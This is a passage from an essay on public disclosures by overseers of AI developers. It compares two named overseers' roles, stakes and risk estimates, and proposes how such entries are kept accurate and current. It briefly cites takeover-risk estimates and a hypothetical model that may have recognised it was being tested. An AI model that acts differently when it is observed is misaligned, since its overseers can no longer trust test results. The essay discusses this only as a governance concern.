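| Career | Led alignment research at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center; trustee of Anthropic's trust until 2024 | Physician; chief executive of Novartis |
| Relevant expertise | AI alignment and testing models | Developing medicines and getting them approved; no AI safety expertise in the announcement |
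| Shares in the developer | None, he said in September | Nearly $10 million of stock, bought through a company he owns with his wife |
| Other material interests | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement, apart from his job at Novartis |
| Outside posts | Adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Alignment Research Center | Chief executive of Novartis; boards of a drug industry association, the University of Chicago and Harvard Medical School |
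| Recusals | In government, from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations; none announced at OpenAI | Not in the announcement |
| Statement on severe AI risk | Estimated a 4% chance of losing control within a year in September; put a takeover within a year at about 10% in November | Not in the announcement |

Even the information in the filled cells took some work to find, because it is scattered across announcements, a forum comment and press coverage of a prospectus. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement didn't mention that Christiano had been a trustee of its main competitor's trust.

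Legal filings may fill some of the cells marked "Not in the announcement". A reader can fairly conclude that Anthropic's announcement gave the public no way to assess how Narasimhan thinks about catastrophe, but not that he is unconcerned, that he has never thought about it, or that the trustees didn't ask him. The blanks about other interests also don't suggest that either man is hiding a conflict.

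An overseer's failure to publish a view would be more informative if every overseer were asked the same question. Suppose half of overseers have a considered view on severe risk, 5% of those publish it voluntarily, and nobody without such a view publishes anything. If an overseer has published nothing, the chance that they have a considered view falls only from 50% to 49%. Now suppose every overseer is asked for a statement, 90% of those with a considered view provide one, and 20% of those without one write something passable. If an overseer provides nothing, the chance falls to 11%.

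### Who should keep the entries accurate?

The organisation an overseer serves should publish her entry on one permanent page. Anthropic would do this for its directors, the trust for its trustees and the Foundation for its safety committee. A named official, such as the company secretary, should check the facts, but the overseer should write and sign her own statement of views. A single page would also clear up simple misunderstandings, such as the one Axios's report caused about Christiano's seats.

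Some disclosures should be updated sooner than others. Directors of listed American companies have to report trades in their own company's shares within two business days, and senior government officials normally have 45 days to report their trades. An AI developer could publish changes to its overseers' posts, recusals and other interests within 30 days. Overseers could review their statements once a year, and after a serious incident or a large change in what AI can do. Old versions should stay online so that readers can compare an overseer's votes with what she said before them.

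An entry is false if a fact in it was wrong when the company published it, or if the overseer didn't hold the opinion she gave. It is misleading if it omits something that would change how a reasonable person understood it. For instance, when Altman told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI, he left out his small indirect stakes. A forecast isn't false just because events turn out differently. If Lund gives a one in ten chance of disaster by 2050 and none happens, she may still have been right about the odds.

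An entry is stale if it was once accurate but no longer is. Christiano's 4% estimate appears to have become stale within about ten weeks. A stale estimate does little harm if it is clearly dated, but a stale list of investments could hide a conflict of interest when the overseer has to vote.

A vote that seems to contradict an earlier statement justifies asking for an explanation, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose Lund approves a model after its testers report that it may have recognised that it was being tested. She may have changed her mind, or later tests may have answered her concern. She could usually say which without revealing how the model works. If she refused to explain, readers would have good reason to trust her next statement less.
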